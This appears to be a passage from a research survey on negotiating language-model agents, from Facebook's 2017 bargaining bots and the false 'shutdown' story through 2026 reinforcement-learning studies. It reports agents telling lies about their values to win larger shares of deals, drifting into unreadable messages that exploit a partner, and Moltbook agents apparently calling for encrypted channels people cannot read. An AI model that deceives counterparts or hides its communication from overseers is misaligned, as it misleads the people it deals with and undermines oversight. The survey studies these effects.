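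Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried to measure beliefs in the same game. They had language models negotiate with each other and used another model to estimate what the listener believed about the speaker's values. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the listener's total error from the start of the conversation to the end, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent.

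This measure might not count the opening demand in the printed example as deceptive. Suppose the human first guesses that the agent values a book at 1, a hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The true values are 0, 5 and 0, so the errors add up to 6. After the agent offers to give up the ball, the human might revise the guess to 1, 3 and 0, which reduces the total error to 3. The human would still be wrong about the books but would have a more accurate picture overall.

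Abdulhai and colleagues compared the bargaining game with three other tasks, in which a speaker tried to sell a house viewing, give nutrition advice or raise money for charity. Of the four, the game had the highest rate of deceptive messages, at about 40%, but the lowest average belief misalignment. Belief misalignment correlated more strongly with human judgments (0.79) than the count of deceptive messages did (0.67). Instructing a model to maximise its points "at all costs" reduced belief misalignment in the game, which is some evidence that pursuing a score is not enough to produce deceit. But instructing a model is not the same as training it on reward, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and no human partner reported any beliefs.

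Lying may still help a negotiator get a better deal. *PieArena* (2026), a study of negotiating language-model agents, analysed 3,270 completed multi-issue deals. Telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a share of the gains about 3.2 percentage points larger. Agents with a better reputation than their opponents got a smaller share. Like score (agreed), these figures leave out failed negotiations, so they cannot show whether lying also makes a deal less likely.

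## Drifting language and failed deals, 2017 to 2026

The best-known conversation from the Facebook project is mostly gibberish. One agent writes variations on "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other keeps answering "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" up to eight times. Lewis and colleagues show part of it in their slides to illustrate what can go wrong in self-play.

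The agents' repetitive messages are an extreme case of language drift, in which an agent's messages move away from normal human language while it trains for reward. Both copies of the model were learning, and they were rewarded only for points, with nothing to keep their messages close to English. If an agent happened to repeat itself before a good deal, the update made that repetition more likely, and its partner could adapt to it.

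In its June 2017 announcement, Facebook described the problem of drifting language and the remedy, which was to keep one copy of the agent fixed and mix supervised updates into the training. Facebook also wrote that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", so the idea of a private language began with the company's own wording.

Yarats and Lewis warn that an agent trained with a fixed partner can still earn a high reward with uninterpretable strings, because the partner never saw anything like them in training and may respond in the agent's favor.

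### From a training problem to a "shutdown"

On 20 June The Atlantic published a longer version of the transcript, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces. Writing for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Sneha (2017) traced what happened next in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*. On 14 July the design site Co.Design ran an article in which Mark Wilson asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. Wilson quoted Lewis and Batra and correctly reported that Facebook had decided to make its agents use ordinary English. Lewis explained, "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

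Later that month Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued in public about the dangers of AI. On 29 July the website Inquisitr combined the transcript with comparisons to Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times and the news agency IANS picked up the story, and IANS wrongly placed the experiment a few days after the Musk–Zuckerberg argument. By 1 August several outlets, including the Independent, had reported that Facebook shut the agents down because of their private language.

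Batra replied in a post on 31 July, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" for confusing a change in an experiment's parameters with unplugging an AI, and adding that agents inventing languages was an established research subject. Wilson, too, told BOOM that Facebook had reprogrammed the agents.

Some of the corrections also contained errors. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* correctly said that nobody had killed an AI, but misleadingly said that the researchers had fixed a software bug, when they had simply failed to reward normal English. The opening sentence of Constantino's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* still described the agents as shut down. The researchers had changed the training before they published the paper, more than six weeks before the headlines.

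The story resurfaced in February 2026 with Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. Some agents there appeared to call for encrypted channels that people could not read. Kahn (2026) interviewed Batra for *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. Batra said that people keep ascribing intentions to things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations".

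The 2017 strings arose during reinforcement learning, whereas the Moltbook agents were already trained language models that did not learn from their posts. Kahn thinks the agents were probably imitating science fiction and human forum posts. Batra pointed out that their training text would also have included the 2017 news stories. A researcher who looked into the most viral Moltbook screenshots linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that a third showed a post that did not exist.

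### Did the strings mean anything?

Kahn treats the garbled messages as an efficient shorthand in which repetition stood for quantity. On this reading, "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. Two observations give this reading some support. According to Language Log, a Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes ended in successful deals. The number of times one agent writes "i" also changes from message to message.

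The linguist who wrote the Language Log post thought the strings resembled what Google Translate then produced from nonsensical input, and doubted that they had the structure of a human language. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, took a position in between, telling The Register that agents with narrow tasks often develop simple signals, closer to Morse code than to language. Such signals could carry information without grammar.

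The transcript fits the shorthand reading poorly in one respect, because "to me" is repeated eight times and the game never has more than seven items to count. The line also breaks off mid-phrase, which suggests a loop that ran until the program cut it short. The occasional deals are weak evidence of shorthand, because two copies that learn together could settle on a fixed habit, such as giving the hats to whoever writes first, without passing any information. A test would be to change the number of repetitions and check whether the deal changed, but neither Facebook's post nor the slides report one.

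### Separating decisions from wording

In 2018 Yarats and Lewis tried to remove the cause of the drift. Their model selects a code for the gist of a message before it generates the wording, so they could apply reinforcement learning to that selection alone and freeze the part that produces English. An update could make the agent ask for the hat more often but could not change how it phrased the request. In tests against another model, this method earned more points than training the whole network did at a similar perplexity.

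They then ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, pairing each worker at random with an agent or another person. Workers rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. The older design in the table generates text word by word, like the agents of 2017.

| | Older design: score | Older design: language | New design: score | New design: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 | 5.42 | 3.68 |
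| With RL | 6.01 | 3.52 | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| With rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 | 7.45 | 3.55 |

People scored 6.64 with each other, and workers rated their language 3.85. The best agent scored higher than 6.64, but it used rollouts and no reinforcement learning. Both agents with reinforcement learning scored below people. In both designs, workers rated these agents' language only slightly lower than the imitators', so the improvement in perplexity made little difference to the people reading the messages.

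The new design's advantage was much smaller against people than against a model. When both designs were trained only by imitation, the new one led by 1.42 points against a model opponent and by 0.12 against people.

The results do not include agreement rates, and Yarats and Lewis don't say whether failed negotiations count as zero. In the 2017 tests with people, ROLLOUTS averaged 5.2 points over all negotiations and 7.1 over completed deals. The nearest equivalent in these results scored 6.99, so the reported scores may well be averages over completed deals. If so, they do not show how often people walked away.

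He and colleagues separated strategy from language in a more traditional way. Hand-written rules translate each message into a coarse category such as propose(price=50), a network chooses the category of the reply, and the program retrieves a suitable sentence from the human dialogues. They compared this agent with a word-by-word agent in the game with books, hats and balls. They kept the practice partner fixed but, for a fair comparison, left out the supervised updates and rollouts.

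The results with Mechanical Turk workers show that drift and failed deals are largely separate problems:

| Agent | Agreement rate | Agent's score | Human-likeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation only | 70% | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Words, RL for own points | 33% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Categories, RL for own points | 38% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Words, RL for equal outcomes | 79% | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Categories, imitation plus rules | 72% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
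| People | 78% | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The word-by-word agent trained to earn points for itself typically chose an offer and repeated one sentence, such as "i need the ball". Using categories made the agent seem more human but barely increased the number of deals. Changing the reward had a much larger effect on the number of deals, as did a hand-written rule that made the agent give up a less valuable item when the two sides disagreed.

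The 33% is also far below the 67.3% that the RL agent reached with people in 2017. The missing supervised updates may explain part of the gap, although the two studies also used different rewards and workers.

The researchers had set the reward for a failed negotiation at −1, which should have discouraged stubbornness. But their simulated partner often agreed after the agent insisted for a few turns, so the agent seldom received this penalty during training.

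### Practising against a stubborn partner

The simulated partner was ready to accept any offer, which *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traced to the human dialogues, about 80% of which end in agreement. When the researchers paired two agents that had trained against such a partner, each kept repeating its demands.

They tried two remedies. One was a "fair" reward that subtracts part of the gap between the players:

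reward = own points − 0.75 × |own points − partner's points|

An 8–4 split is then worth 5 to the player with more points, while a 6–6 split is worth 6. The other remedy was to train a selfish agent in the usual way, freeze it, and have a new agent practise against it. The researchers counted any conversation that reached 20 messages as a failure and gave both sides zero points.

Each of the six resulting agents had about 100 conversations with people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Scores in the table include failed negotiations.

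| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Joint score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Supervised model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Fair | Supervised model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |
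| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |

Practising against a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failures. It also made the agent less demanding, since its average score in completed deals fell from 6.96 to 6.54 points. These changes roughly cancelled out, and the researchers found no significant differences in the agents' own scores overall. The people they negotiated with gained most, about 1.5 points each.

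The fair reward prevented failed deals with every practice partner, and people were more satisfied with the agents trained on it. A designer who cares about the human negotiator can reward fairness directly. Training with the selfish partner is a more interesting test of the diagnosis, because the agent learned to compromise even though its reward counted only its own points.

Even the agent trained in the usual way ended fewer conversations without a deal than the 2017 RL agent (19.8% compared with 32.7%). Differences in pay may have contributed. Chawla and colleagues offered a lottery bonus that depended on performance and effort, so walking away may have cost their participants more. The researchers also tried training one agent against several partners that were not kept fixed, but training became unstable, as it had in 2017.

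### Self-play with language models

By 2024 researchers could start from general-purpose language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text and can play the game from written instructions. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Two copies played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, with each player's reward set to:

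own points + λ × partner's points

Setting λ to 0 gives the original game, setting it to 1 makes the game fully cooperative, and setting it to −1 makes it strictly competitive. The researchers also collected 1,175 dialogues between the models and people on Mechanical Turk. They paid the workers $0.20 per point, so walking away cost the workers money.

| Game and partner | Score before self-play | Best score after | Agreement before | Agreement after ten rounds |
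|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, copy of the model | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Original, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, copy of the model | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Cooperative scores add both players' points, up to a maximum of 19.

In the strictly competitive version, one player's gain is the other's loss, so whoever would come off worse in a deal is better off without one. The best models routinely failed to reach deals with people, and self-play did not improve their results against GPT-4.

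In the original game, almost all of the model's improvement with people came from completing more deals. The correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29 over all games with people, but −0.04 when the researchers excluded games that ended without a deal. They conclude that the model learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but did not become a better bargainer. It ended up doing about as well with people as the 2017 model trained only to imitate them, which averaged 4.7 points and also reached agreement 76.5% of the time, although the workers and their pay were different.

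Both copies of the model changed after every round. This had produced gibberish in 2017, but this time the messages remained usable with people. In the original game they became shorter and less varied. By GPT-4's labels, the share of messages containing a lie about values, an impossible offer or a contradiction fell from 27% to 6%. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for serious drift, or that stronger language models are less prone to it. The training method may also have helped, since the model imitated only complete dialogues that had gone well.

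Another way to prevent drift is to keep the agent close to a model of human text. Liao and colleagues cite Cicero, a 2022 agent that played the board game Diplomacy at a human level, as an example of this approach. Mike Lewis co-wrote the paper on Cicero.

### Training for reward in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have returned to reinforcement learning, but they test their negotiators against other models, not people. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on scenarios from the Facebook game, with an untrained copy as its partner. After each batch of 400 conversations, they fitted a second model to predict how well a conversation would turn out after a given reply. They then trained the negotiator to write replies with good predicted outcomes. Like the 2017 rollouts, this predictor estimates where a reply will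 lead, but it doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation.

Their score counts a five-point deal as 1 and falls by 10% with each further turn. On new scenarios, it rose from 0.52 to 0.70 over at most four rounds. The model revealed its own values less often and learned to trade items worth little to it for items worth more. The gain came partly from faster agreement and partly from better deals.

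Price bargaining has only one issue, so there is nothing to trade and an agent can gain only by pushing harder. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a fixed seller. The buyer's reward was 1 if it paid only the seller's cost, and 0 if it paid its full budget or the negotiation failed. The buyer quickly learned to open with very low offers. From about the 12th to the 20th training step, the seller kept refusing and the deal rate collapsed. The buyer then raised its offers, and later lowered them again while keeping the seller in the conversation.

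On 128 new products, the trained buyer closed 92% of deals with the seller used in training, compared with 73% before training. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller not used in training, it closed only 75%. GPT-5.4 closed 91% as the buyer in the same test, but its average reward was 0.18, compared with 0.41 for the trained model. Hard bargaining brought a higher average reward even though it lost more deals, unlike in the 2017 tests of reinforcement learning with people. Whether people would accept the trained buyer's tactics is unknown.

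Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate artificial negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the available gains but led them to close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger model then restored the deal rate but reduced their share of the gains. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a losing one.

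A seller with several potential buyers can also look for a better one. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and Xiao (2026) report that their trained seller learned to probe for buyers with larger budgets, and that its strategies carried over to unfamiliar negotiating styles.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, found both 2017 problems in one experiment. They trained language models of four sizes as sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten issues. The sellers practiced against two GPT models and were tested against a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5. Training penalized every seller for moving too far from its starting model, which serves much the same purpose as the supervised updates of 2017.

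Each seller went through 1,152 test negotiations, scored from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract. The learning rate sets the size of each training update. At the standard rate, training raised the smallest seller's score by 0.001 and the largest's by 0.078. Tripling the rate clearly improved the smallest seller's score. At ten times the standard rate, it still beat its untrained version, but 92% of its messages contained fragments of the code it used to submit offers, and 53% began with "I appreciate". Most of its gain came against the GPT buyer, the buyer most closely related to its practice partners.
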